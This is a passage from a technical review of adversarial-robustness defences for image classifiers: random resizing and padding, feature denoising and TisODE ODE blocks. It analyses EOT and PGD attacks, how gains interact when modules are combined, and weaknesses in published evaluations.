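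A small example shows why one draw misleads. Suppose that, for each pixel, the gradient is +1 under 60% of the patterns and −1 under the other 40%. The average gradient is +0.2, so the attacker should raise every pixel. Now let the attacker take one FGSM step of size $\epsilon$, using the average of $k$ sampled gradients, and let the network then make its own fresh draw. To a linear approximation, the results are:

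| Gradients averaged ($k$) | Pixels moved the wrong way | Average rise in loss per pixel under a fresh pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.04 $\epsilon$ |
| 11 | 25% | 0.10 $\epsilon$ |
| 31 | 13% | 0.15 $\epsilon$ |
| 101 | 2% | 0.19 $\epsilon$ |
| All patterns | 0% | 0.20 $\epsilon$ |

A step based on a single gradient raises the loss by a full $\epsilon$ per pixel under the pattern used to compute it, but by only 0.04 $\epsilon$ under a fresh pattern. Nearly all of the apparent success disappears, roughly as it did for the attacks prepared for one fixed pattern. Averaging about a hundred gradients makes the step almost five times as effective on fresh patterns. The number of samples needed depends on how much the gradients vary between patterns and hardly at all on how many patterns there are, so having 12,528 patterns hinders the attacker much less than that number suggests.

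### What the attack left of the defence

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack random resizing and padding on Inception-v3, testing 1,000 ImageNet images. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. The strongest attack in the defence's original paper, FGSM, left accuracy at 32.8% with a larger budget of 10/255.

Athalye and colleagues also made the attack's task harder than usual. It had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random, and it counted as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. An image that fools the network on 90% of draws would pass that test only about a third of the time. The attack still succeeded on every image. Athalye and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting, meaning that the 21-pattern attack worked against the patterns it was built on but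 against few others. Their result agrees with that of Uesato and colleagues for the same defence.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that the defence was even weaker, because an attack could break it without averaging over random samples. The earlier EOT attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. Gao and colleagues used 200 steps with one sample each and still fooled the network on every image.

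This seems to conflict with the example above, but the two differ in the number of steps. PGD with one sample per step makes a new draw at each step, so the errors average out over many steps. In the example, a pixel moves the right way on 60% of steps and the wrong way on 40%. After 200 small steps, it is on average 40 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 14, so almost no pixel ends up on the wrong side. Gao and colleagues call this an implicit expectation across iterations. In the original tests, the attackers fixed their patterns in advance, so their attacks did not average over the whole range of draws.

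The same approach broke four other randomised defences, with success rates of at least 96.1% without EOT. Gao and colleagues argue that most of these defences weren't random enough to stop an ordinary attack run for enough steps. They don't recommend dropping EOT, which they find helps the attack when a defence is random enough.

### Why more randomness is an awkward remedy

A designer could respond by making the random transformations more extreme, but Gao and colleagues argue that this involves a trade-off. The random layer has an effect only if the classifier's answer for an image varies between draws, and that variation also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The designer then has to retrain the network to tolerate the transformations, which removes the variation that the defence relied on.

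They illustrate this with a classifier that sees one number. Inputs from one class have mean +1 and inputs from the other have mean −1, both with standard deviation 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 before classification. With a standard deviation of 1 for that number and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, all inputs | Robust accuracy, inputs correct before the attack |
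|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier then adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the measure in the last column, where adding the random number appears to help. The benefit shrinks as the designer restores the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and a majority vote over many draws removes it completely. In the middle column, which counts all inputs, the defence lowers robust accuracy from the start. The last column shows a benefit only because the defence misclassifies many inputs before any attack, and the inputs that remain are easier to defend.

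The argument fits random resizing and padding fairly well, although the toy classifier proves nothing about deep networks. The networks classified over 97% of the resized images correctly without any retraining, so they were already close to invariant. By this reasoning, the defence never offered much protection. Heavier randomness does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tuned a defence made of many random transforms and still found that it was not robust on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

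Some researchers credit randomness with making attacks harder. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated three randomised defences, including one that crops and rescales images, but took more effort as the randomness increased. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. That seems right against a white-box attacker with ordinary hardware, and 200 gradient steps take little computation anyway.

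The extra work randomisation creates for an attacker matters more when the attacker can only send images to the network and read the answers. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, compared 16 models and found randomised defences generally more robust to such query attacks. In conference slides on the limits of these defences, Gao agrees that they still make black-box attacks harder but judges them unpromising overall. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) discusses random preprocessing as a defence against query attacks. An attacker who estimates gradients from the network's scores gets the score of a transformed image instead of the one submitted, which misleads the search. The paper also notes that preprocessing can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

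An attacker can also exploit the randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the network mislabels an image on 10% of draws, the attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts and is often unnecessary for its robustness. It recommends also testing a deterministic version of any randomised defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly found, after breaking several defences, that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason to include it.

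### Averaging features that resemble each other

Feature denoising works inside the network. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images. The strong features of a clean image were mostly on its meaningful parts, but in the attacked copy features were also active across the background, although the pixels had hardly changed. A network's layers can enlarge a perturbation as they pass it on, and Xie and colleagues treated the result as noise to filter out. They say they could see this noise but had trouble measuring it, because changing a network also changes the scale of its features.

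A feature map has $N$ positions, and at each position $i$ the network holds a list of numbers, $x_i$, one per channel. The filter they found best, non-local means, replaces each list with a weighted average of the lists at all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{j=1}^{N} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight $w$ is large when two positions hold similar features, wherever they are in the picture, and $Z$ normalises the result. There are two versions. The Gaussian one uses

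$$w(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(\frac{a(x_i)^{\top} b(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w(x_i, x_j)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are trained linear maps and $d$ is the number of channels. The weights add up to 1, and the computation is the same as the self-attention in language models. The dot-product version has no trained parts:

$$w(x_i, x_j) = x_i^{\top} x_j, \qquad Z(x) = N$$

Rearranging the dot-product version shows what it does to noise:

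$$y_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j x_j^{\top}\right) x_i$$

The matrix in brackets is the same for every position. It strengthens combinations of channels that occur across much of the picture and weakens rare ones, so the filter removes isolated noise but passes noise that is consistent across the picture. Suppose a map has 100 positions and two channels, and each position holds (2, 0). If an attacker changes one position to (2, 1), the filter's output there is (8.02, 0.05), and the false signal in the second channel drops from half the size of the true one to under 1% of it. If the attacker changes all 100 positions to (2, 1), the output is (10, 5) everywhere, and the false signal is still half as large as the true one. The Gaussian version has the same limitation, since averaging identical features leaves them unchanged.

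The full denoising block adds two parts:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The matrix $W$ is a 1×1 convolution, a trained layer that mixes the channels at each position separately. The term $x_i$ is a skip connection, which carries the original features, including their noise, past the filter in case the averaging has removed something useful. In the example with one altered position, setting $W$ to a quarter of the identity gives about (4.0, 1.0), so the false signal falls only from a half to a quarter of the true signal. Training determines how much of the filtered version is mixed in.

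The network failed to train without the skip connection. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below that of a network with no denoising.

### Separating the filter from adversarial training

Xie and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy under 10-step PGD from the previous best of 27.9% to 55.7%, with attacks that moved each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 256. Most of that gain came from a larger network and very thorough adversarial training rather than from denoising. The training used 30 attack steps for every batch and ran on 128 graphics processors for about two days. They trained a 152-layer residual network this way both with and without four denoising blocks.

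| Adversarially trained network | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| Gain (points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The filter accounts for 3.2 points of the 27.8-point improvement over the earlier record, and the stronger baseline accounts for the rest. On 50,000 images, a 3.2-point difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. However, Xie and colleagues report repeated training runs only for a network trained on clean images, so the variation between adversarial training runs is unknown.

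Denoising's three-point gain under attack is harder to interpret because, as the first column shows, accuracy rose by almost as much when there was no attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives a rough idea of how much accuracy each network kept under attack. For the 10-step attack the figure is 84% without denoising and 85% with it, and for the 2,000-step attack it is 63% and 65%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adversarial training producing a better classifier when the network contains these blocks, and a smaller part from resisting perturbations.

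Extra capacity is not the main reason feature denoising improves robustness. Xie and colleagues built a control in which each block kept its 1×1 convolution and skip connection but had no filter. It did worse under attack than every type of denoising they tried, including simple averaging over neighbouring positions, which used the same number of parameters as the control. Four ordinary residual blocks also did worse, although they are larger than the denoising blocks.

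A separate black-box test distinguishes the filter's effect from that of the added layers. Each of the five best attacks from the 2017 contest altered every image by up to 32 brightness steps per pixel, and a network scored on an image only if it classified all five versions correctly. The baseline reached 43.1%, the control without filters 44.1%, and the Gaussian filter 46.4%, so about one point of the 3.3-point gain came from the added layers and 2.3 from the filter. Here the local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no clear improvement on the control, so comparing distant parts of the picture seems to matter. Accuracy rose to 49.5% with a filter after every residual block.

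Xie and colleagues also added denoising blocks to networks trained on clean images, without adversarial training. This changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but they report no attacks on those networks. Their ablation therefore measures what denoising adds to adversarial training, not what it does alone. Its effect alone would be the closer comparison for Yan and colleagues' networks, which were trained with random noise.

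### How far others have checked the denoising result

Xie and colleagues tested the denoising network with a strong white-box attack. They computed gradients through the filters and ran up to 2,000 steps, and the attack's progress levelled off in the second thousand. However, the attack aimed at a randomly chosen label. Causing any error is easier, as Athalye and colleagues point out, so robust accuracy against an untargeted attack could be considerably lower than 42.6%. On the other hand, the attack was harder to resist because it could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps. This is about four times the 4/255 budget that *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, uses for ImageNet, so the network's results aren't comparable with those in the ranking.

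Dong and colleagues benchmarked both of Xie's modules and measured a clean accuracy of 77.0% for random resizing and padding and 64.3% for feature denoising, against 78.0% for an undefended network. The networks differ, but the gap mainly reflects the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, a loss that Xie and colleagues also reported. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained models were the most robust in general. They also found that the ranking of two defences can reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes, so a three-point lead measured at one budget calls for caution.

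*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also independently tested the released denoising model, using a new attack that prepares its images on other networks. The attack was less effective on this model than on other defended models. The paper offers two explanations, the filters and the large budget used in training, but the test cannot separate their effects. Neither of these studies repeats the most important comparison, between two adversarially trained networks that differ only in the filter.

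### A hidden draw and a changed computation

Random resizing and padding does not change the classifier's weights, but it hides from the attacker which resizing and padding pattern will be used. Xie and colleagues used the C&W attack to prepare images against Inception-v3 with one fixed pattern. The network's accuracy on these images was 1.1% with that same pattern and 97.4% with a random one. The difference is entirely due to the attacker not knowing which pattern will be drawn, and an attacker who averages over possible patterns no longer needs to know.

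The denoising filter makes the same calculation every time, and an attacker can differentiate through it and design perturbations against it. Such a filter can still mask gradients by accident, but its gain held steady at three points when a longer attack lowered both networks' accuracy by 13 points.

Averaging also makes the two modules easier to compare. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging a randomised classifier's output over all its draws gives a deterministic classifier, and argues that a fair test should attack this averaged classifier. Athalye and colleagues' result suggests that the averaged classifier for random resizing and padding around an ordinary network has almost no robustness at the budget they used.

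## What happened when the modules were combined in one network?

Yan and colleagues combined TisODE with feature denoising in one kind of network and with input randomisation in another. Under every attack, each combination kept more accuracy than either of its modules did alone, but in most cases the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The highest scores came from the randomised networks, where PGD did suspiciously little damage.

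### Six networks on two sets of digits

The experiment used only the two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. All the networks trained on the original images and on copies with random Gaussian noise. Yan and colleagues used the same training conditions and attacks when they tested TisODE against the plain CNN, so the two sets of results can be compared.

These networks had no adversarial training, unlike the denoising networks that Xie and colleagues attacked, so the experiment tests the filter in a setting their attacks did not cover. It uses a single dot-product filter, just before the classifier.

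That position changes what the filter can do. The classifier begins by averaging each channel over all positions in the feature map. Write $\bar{x}$ for that average and $M$ for the matrix $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}$, by which the dot-product filter multiplies the features at every position. If the block has its original form, $\hat{x}_i = x_i + W y_i$, the classifier receives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{x}_i = \bar{x} + W M \bar{x}$$

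The plain network already computes the average $\bar{x}$. A false signal at one position in a hundred contributes only a hundredth of its strength to that average, with or without a filter. At this point in the network, the filter mainly changes the balance between channels. It does little more to remove local noise, which was the original reason for using it.

Yan and colleagues don't state the range of sizes they used for input randomisation. If they kept the proportions of the original defence, a 28-pixel MNIST digit would be resized to 28, 29 or 30 pixels and placed in a 31-pixel frame. That gives 16 + 9 + 4 = 29 possible combinations of size and position, compared with 12,528 in the original defence. An attacker could average over all 29.

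These MNIST results are means and standard deviations over three training runs. The TisODE column comes from the earlier comparison. "Noise" means random noise with a standard deviation of 100/255.

| MNIST test | CNN | TisODE | CNN + denoising | TisODE + denoising | CNN + randomisation | TisODE + randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 99.6 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 99.4 ± 0.0 | 95.3 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 0.1 |
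| FGSM 0.3 | 54.2 ± 1.1 | 75.7 ± 1.4 | 74.0 ± 4.1 | 80.6 ± 2.3 | 78.1 ± 2.2 | 86.8 ± 2.3 |
| FGSM 0.5 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 26.5 ± 3.8 | 32.6 ± 5.3 | 40.4 ± 5.7 | 36.7 ± 2.1 | 49.1 ± 0.2 |
| PGD 0.2 | 32.9 ± 3.7 | 67.4 ± 1.5 | 58.9 ± 4.0 | 72.6 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 88.8 ± 0.9 |
| PGD 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.2 ± 1.0 | 8.2 ± 2.6 | 28.2 ± 3.6 | 55.5 ± 2.9 | 66.0 ± 0.9 |

On SVHN, the random noise has a standard deviation of 35/255:

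| SVHN test | CNN | TisODE | CNN + denoising | TisODE + denoising | CNN + randomisation | TisODE + randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.1 | 92.4 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 84.9 ± 1.2 | 91.7 ± 0.5 |
| FGSM 5/255 | 25.3 ± 0.6 | 51.6 ± 1.2 | 43.8 ± 1.4 | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 65.8 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 1.2 |
| FGSM 8/255 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 38.2 ± 1.9 | 31.5 ± 3.0 | 48.2 ± 2.0 | 54.7 ± 1.2 | 61.9 ± 1.8 |
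| PGD 3/255 | 32.4 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 0.9 | 40.0 ± 2.6 | 53.4 ± 2.9 | 74.0 ± 0.5 | 81.6 ± 0.8 |
| PGD 5/255 | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 28.2 ± 0.3 | 19.6 ± 3.4 | 32.3 ± 1.0 | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 0.5 |

### Better than either module, but less than the sum

Yan and colleagues test what TisODE adds to a network that already has one of the other modules. Their table of combinations leaves out TisODE alone, which makes some combinations look more useful than they are. Under PGD with a budget of 3/255 on SVHN, adding TisODE to the denoising network raises accuracy from 40.0% to 53.4%. But TisODE alone reaches 52.0%, so adding denoising to TisODE gains only 1.4 points, which is less than the combined network's standard deviation of 2.9 points.

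TisODE with randomisation and TisODE with denoising each score higher than the better of the two modules used alone in all eight attack settings. The margin is 6.5 to 12.4 points with randomisation and 1.4 to 15.0 points with denoising.

Under PGD with a budget of 5/255 on SVHN, the gain from TisODE does not fully add to the gain from randomisation or denoising. TisODE alone gains 14.2 points over the CNN and randomisation alone gains 50.5, which sum to 64.7. Together they gain 57.0, so the interaction (the combined gain minus the sum of the separate gains) is −7.7. Denoising alone gains 5.6 points. Denoising and TisODE together gain 18.3, compared with a sum of 19.8, so the interaction is −1.5.

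Yan and colleagues don't calculate interactions, so the figures below are calculated from their published means. The ± figures combine the four standard deviations, assuming that training runs vary independently. They describe single runs, and the uncertainty of a three-run mean is a little over half as large. The "error rule" columns give the difference between the observed accuracy and the accuracy expected if each module removed the same fraction of errors in the pair as it does alone.

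| Attack | TisODE + denoising: interaction | Against error rule | TisODE + randomisation: interaction | Against error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | −14.9 ± 5.0 | −5.6 | −12.8 ± 3.6 | −1.6 |
| MNIST, FGSM 0.5 | −2.9 ± 8.8 | −0.8 | +1.7 ± 4.5 | +4.4 |
| MNIST, PGD 0.2 | −20.8 ± 6.1 | −7.4 | −25.3 ± 4.5 | −1.3 |
| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | +6.8 ± 4.6 | +7.9 | −2.7 ± 3.2 | +4.6 |
| SVHN, FGSM 5/255 | −12.3 ± 2.6 | −5.8 | −17.7 ± 1.8 | −3.4 |
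| SVHN, FGSM 8/255 | −9.2 ± 4.1 | −3.5 | −18.7 ± 3.0 | −6.2 |
| SVHN, PGD 3/255 | −6.2 ± 4.0 | −4.0 | −12.0 ± 1.4 | +0.1 |
| SVHN, PGD 5/255 | −1.5 ± 3.6 | −0.6 | −7.7 ± 1.1 | +0.6 |

Fourteen of the 16 interactions are negative, and some had to be, because adding the modules' separate gains to the baseline gives an accuracy above 100%. For TisODE with randomisation on MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.2, the total is 114.1%. Even a perfect network would have had an interaction of −14.1 points, more than half of the observed −25.3.

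Allowing for the ceiling with the error rule changes which pair looks better. By plain addition, TisODE overlaps more with randomisation (an average interaction of −11.9) than with denoising (−7.6). By the error rule, TisODE with randomisation does as well as two unrelated modules would. It is above the prediction in four settings and below it in four, with an average difference of about a third of a point. On SVHN, the rule predicts 81.5% and 70.4% for this pair under the two PGD attacks, and the observed figures are 81.6% and 71.0%. TisODE with denoising falls short of the rule in seven of the eight settings, by 2.5 points on average. The interactions with randomisation are more negative mostly because randomisation gains more on its own, so plain addition double counts more.

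The 16 figures provide less evidence than 16 independent results would, because they all come from six types of network on two datasets. For example, if the three plain CNNs on SVHN happened to train badly, that would affect all eight SVHN interactions.

### The one large positive interaction

Under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, TisODE alone gains 13.2 points and denoising alone gains 8.2. Together they gain 28.2, which is 6.8 more than the sum of their separate gains. Each result is a mean of three runs, and the uncertainty on the 6.8-point excess is about 2.6 points. The excess narrowly misses significance at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. It is also the largest positive value among 16 such comparisons, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

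If the effect is real, it needn't mean that the modules help each other. The same pair on the same dataset has an interaction of −20.8 when the budget is 0.2. Counting correct answers can produce this reversal by itself. Suppose that a change of 0.15 per pixel is enough to fool the CNN on some image, that either module alone raises the required change to 0.25, and that both together raise it to 0.35. In terms of the change the network can withstand, the gains add exactly. Scored as right or wrong, they don't:

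| Budget | CNN | TisODE | Denoising | Both | Interaction for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | wrong | right | right | right | −1 |
| 0.3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | +1 |

At the smaller budget, either module is enough on its own, so adding the second brings no further gain. At the larger budget, both are needed, and the whole gain comes from combining them. The CNN's accuracy of 0.0% at a budget of 0.3 suggests that many images needed both modules.

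Kang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they combined TisODE with a different module. They replaced the trained final layer with a fixed one whose class directions are as far apart as possible. Their baseline was a plain ODE network instead of a CNN, and they trained without noise or adversarial examples. The interactions here are again calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | ODE network | Fixed layer added | TisODE | TisODE + fixed layer | Interaction |
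|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM 0.3 | 31.4% | 52.8% | 45.9% | 63.5% | −3.8 |
| MNIST, PGD 0.3 | 0.29% | 0.30% | 0.4% | 20.2% | +19.8 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.1 | 12.9% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 41.9% | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD 0.1 | 7.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 16.2% | +1.9 |

Under PGD on MNIST, neither change helps on its own, but together they keep a fifth of the images correctly classified. Kang and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between training runs, so this could be a lucky run, but the threshold example would produce the same pattern. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the combination does worse than the fixed layer alone, so adding TisODE to another defence doesn't always help, even in tests as limited as these.

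### Random noise and the cost of randomisation

Combining the modules helps less on images with random noise. On MNIST, adding randomisation lowers TisODE's accuracy from 99.6% to 97.6%, below the plain CNN's 98.7%. On SVHN, it lowers accuracy from 94.9% to 91.7%. Adding denoising makes almost no difference, with changes of −0.2 and +0.3 points.

Yan and colleagues found that randomisation made the CNN worse on noisy images and that TisODE made up for the loss. On SVHN, the plain CNN scores 90.6%, the randomised CNN 84.9% and the combined network 91.7%. Because the loss arises only when randomisation is added, TisODE alone is the better choice for someone who mainly expects noisy images.

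The noise results also cast some doubt on the attack results. The ODE block made networks less sensitive to both random noise and attacks. Randomisation made the CNN more sensitive to random noise, yet seemed to raise its accuracy under PGD from 14.0% to 64.5%. One would expect this if randomisation disrupted the attack but left the classifier as fragile as before, although a defence could in principle make a network both more sensitive to noise and more robust to attacks.

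### A many-step attack that barely beats one step

A comparison of FGSM and PGD gives a stronger reason for doubt. At the same budget, PGD should usually do much more damage than the single step of FGSM. With a budget of 5/255 on SVHN, it does so on every network except the randomised ones:

| SVHN network | FGSM 5/255 | PGD 5/255 | Fall in points | Fall as a share of FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
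| CNN | 25.3% | 14.0% | 11.3 | 45% |
| TisODE | 51.6% | 28.2% | 23.4 | 45% |
| CNN + denoising | 43.8% | 19.6% | 24.2 | 55% |
| TisODE + denoising | 57.8% | 32.3% | 25.5 | 44% |
| CNN + randomisation | 65.8% | 64.5% | 1.3 | 2% |
| TisODE + randomisation | 74.4% | 71.0% | 3.4 | 5% |

Under PGD, the four networks without randomisation keep about half of their accuracy under FGSM, while the two with randomisation keep almost all of it. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the contrast is in the same direction but weaker. The CNN's accuracy falls from 54.2% under FGSM to zero under PGD, and the randomised CNN's falls from 78.1% to 55.5%.

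The small difference between the two attacks seems much more likely to come from PGD working badly on the randomised networks than from a loss that is almost linear within the budget. PGD may have taken too few steps, used too few random draws, or prepared its images for one fixed pattern of resizing and padding. If the loss were almost linear, one step would already find nearly the worst perturbation, but there is no obvious reason why resizing and padding would make the loss linear.

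We can't tell from the published descriptions which of these happened, because Yan and colleagues don't state the number of PGD steps or mention averaging gradients over random draws. Yan repeats the results in his thesis chapter on ODE networks without adding either detail. The code is public, so other researchers could check the attack and rerun it with more steps and with averaging.

This matters for the additivity result because averaging over random draws broke the original version of the randomisation defence. If a better attack on the SVHN networks removed everything that randomisation seems to add, the randomised CNN would fall to 14.0% and the combined network to 28.2%, the scores of the CNN and TisODE without randomisation. The interaction would be exactly zero even though randomisation was useless. The close match between the randomised pair and the error rule may only reflect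 how two modules jointly affect a weak attack.

The combination of TisODE and denoising does not show this warning sign, because PGD lowers its accuracy by about the same fraction as the CNN's. The finding that it beats either module alone is therefore more credible than the randomised pair's higher scores, though it still depends on a PGD attack with an unknown number of steps.

### TisODE with adversarial training

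In an appendix, Yan and colleagues also trained the CNN, the ODENet (the network with a plain ODE block) and TisODE on MNIST with adversarial examples generated by FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

| MNIST, adversarially trained with FGSM | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 100/255 | 58.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| FGSM 0.3 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| FGSM 0.5 | 21.1% | 36.0% | 66.5% |
| PGD 0.3 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 78.9% |

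All three networks are almost perfectly accurate against FGSM, the attack they trained on, but PGD with the same perturbation budget reduces the CNN's accuracy to 5.3%. The CNN had learned to resist FGSM but not other perturbations of the same size, and the ODENet did little better.

TisODE keeps 78.9% accuracy under PGD, 66.6 points more than the ODENet. In the networks trained with random noise, its advantage at this budget was only 0.2 points. If the result is real, it is by far TisODE's largest gain over a plain ODE block in the study, and TisODE with adversarial training would be a better combination to pursue than either of the two in the main experiment. But Yan and colleagues report no standard deviations for it. It could be an unusually good run, or the network could be hindering PGD in a way that a better attack would overcome.

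The appendix has enough results to estimate roughly how the plain ODE block interacts with adversarial training. The estimate uses the networks trained on clean images as the baseline, which seems right because the adversarially trained CNN scores 58.0% on noisy images, close to the 56.4% of a CNN trained only on clean ones. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.5, the clean-trained CNN scores 8.3% and the clean-trained ODENet 14.3%. The ODE block alone therefore adds 6.0 points, adversarial training alone adds 12.8, and the two together add 27.7, which is 8.9 more than the sum of their separate gains. With a budget of 0.3, the combined gain is 17.4 points less than the sum, because adversarial training alone already brings the CNN to 98.4% and leaves almost no room for improvement.

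Yan and colleagues also say that TisODE works well with a neural stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to the dynamics of an ODE block, but they give no figures for that combination.

### Errors that were there before the attack

The robust accuracies count only images that each network classified correctly before the attack, so the networks aren't all scored on the same images. If a module makes a network misclassify more unattacked images, those errors don't directly lower its robust accuracy.

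For the CNN and TisODE this hardly matters, because their clean accuracies are similar. Yan gives no clean accuracies for the networks with denoising or randomisation. The noise results suggest that randomisation may have a cost, and a few points can change the interaction considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that the randomised CNN classified 85% of clean SVHN images correctly and the combined network 91%. Under PGD with a budget of 5/255, the accuracies over all test images would then be:

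| SVHN network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on images correct before the attack | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 95% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| TisODE | 95% | 28.2% | 26.8% |
| CNN + randomisation | 85% (assumed) | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| TisODE + randomisation | 91% (assumed) | 71.0% | 64.6% |

The interaction would be −3.7 instead of −7.7. With different assumptions it could move the other way.

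This measure has a further problem for randomised networks, which may classify an image correctly under one random pattern and incorrectly under another, even without an attack. An image that passed the first check could therefore fail later just because the random pattern changed. Yan and colleagues don't describe how they handled such images.

Combining modules can also lower clean accuracy more than either module does alone. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kang and colleagues, the plain ODE network classified 87.0% of clean images correctly. The fixed final layer lowered that to 85.0%, and TisODE raised it slightly to 87.4%, but the two together reached only 81.8%. Any similar loss in the pairs that Yan and colleagues tested would not be directly visible in their robust accuracies.

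### Two networks that nobody seems to have tested

Each of the three modules can be present or absent, so there are eight possible networks. Yan and colleagues report six of them, leaving out randomisation with denoising and all three modules together. There appears to be no published test of either missing network within this design, and no independent replication of the two pairs they did test.

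The existing results don't determine what the full combination would do. For PGD with a budget of 5/255 on SVHN, adding the three separate gains predicts 84.3% accuracy. Extending the error rule to three modules predicts 72.3%:

$$e_{\text{all}} = \frac{e_{\text{TisODE}} \times e_{\text{denoising}} \times e_{\text{randomisation}}}{e_0^2} = \frac{71.8 \times 80.4 \times 35.5}{86.0^2} \approx 27.7\%$$

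TisODE with randomisation already scores 71.0%. The error rule predicts that including the denoising filter would barely raise this score, while adding the separate gains predicts a much stronger network. Adding the gains can also produce an impossible score, such as 140.1% under PGD with a budget of 0.2 on MNIST. The error rule's prediction is more plausible because the rule fits the result for TisODE with randomisation well, but denoising and randomisation could interact in a way that pairing each with TisODE doesn't reveal.

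A later paper, *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023), tests neither of the two pairs and is poor evidence of an independent replication of the scores for TisODE alone. It reports 67.47% for TisODE on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.2 and 13.7% with a budget of 0.3, against 67.4% and 13.2% in the original study. The scores for the comparison networks are within about a quarter of a point of the originals. Such close agreement is surprising because Purohit describes different training, with cropped and rotated images and no weight decay. Oddly, the ordinary residual network's accuracy on MNIST is also lower under FGSM with a stated budget of 5/255 (28.2%) than under PGD with a budget ten times as large (32.67%). One of the labels may be wrong, or the PGD attack may have been very weak.

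A small experiment on a personal blog, *neural ode robustness* (2020), illustrates how much such results can vary between training runs. It compared an ordinary residual network with one that takes four smaller Euler steps, a crude version of an ODE block. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.15, the ordinary network averaged 57.5% over 15 runs and the one with smaller steps averaged 63.4% over 11, with standard deviations of 27 and 23 points. Most runs did very badly and some did much better, so three runs of each could have favoured either network. Adversarial training with FGSM reduced the standard deviations to 0.6 and 0.3 points, and the advantage of the smaller steps fell from 5.9 points to 0.6. Noise training also reduced the variation in the CNN results of Yan and colleagues, where the standard deviation on MNIST under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fell from 8.9 points to 1.1. Their use of only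 three runs per network is therefore less of a weakness than it would be for networks trained only on clean images.

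## Do the gains of ODE blocks survive stronger attacks?

The gains have mostly disappeared where researchers have tried stronger attacks. Two ODE-based defences that seemed to match or improve on adversarial training lost their advantage when the attack changed. Researchers have scrutinised TisODE less. The usual explanation for the first defence's failure is that an adaptive solver distorts gradients. This doesn't apply directly to TisODE, because Yan and colleagues solved their equations with fixed steps.

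### A block that preserves the size of a perturbation

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a more stable ODE block and then found evidence against its apparent robustness themselves. The block holds two sets of features, $x$ and $z$, which drive each other through the same weight matrix $W$. Without the activation function, the equations are

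$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -W^{\top} z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = W x$$

The combined matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it only changes its sign. The effect on the total size of the state is easy to compute:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|x\|^2 + \|z\|^2\right) = -2x^{\top}W^{\top}z + 2z^{\top}Wx = 0$$

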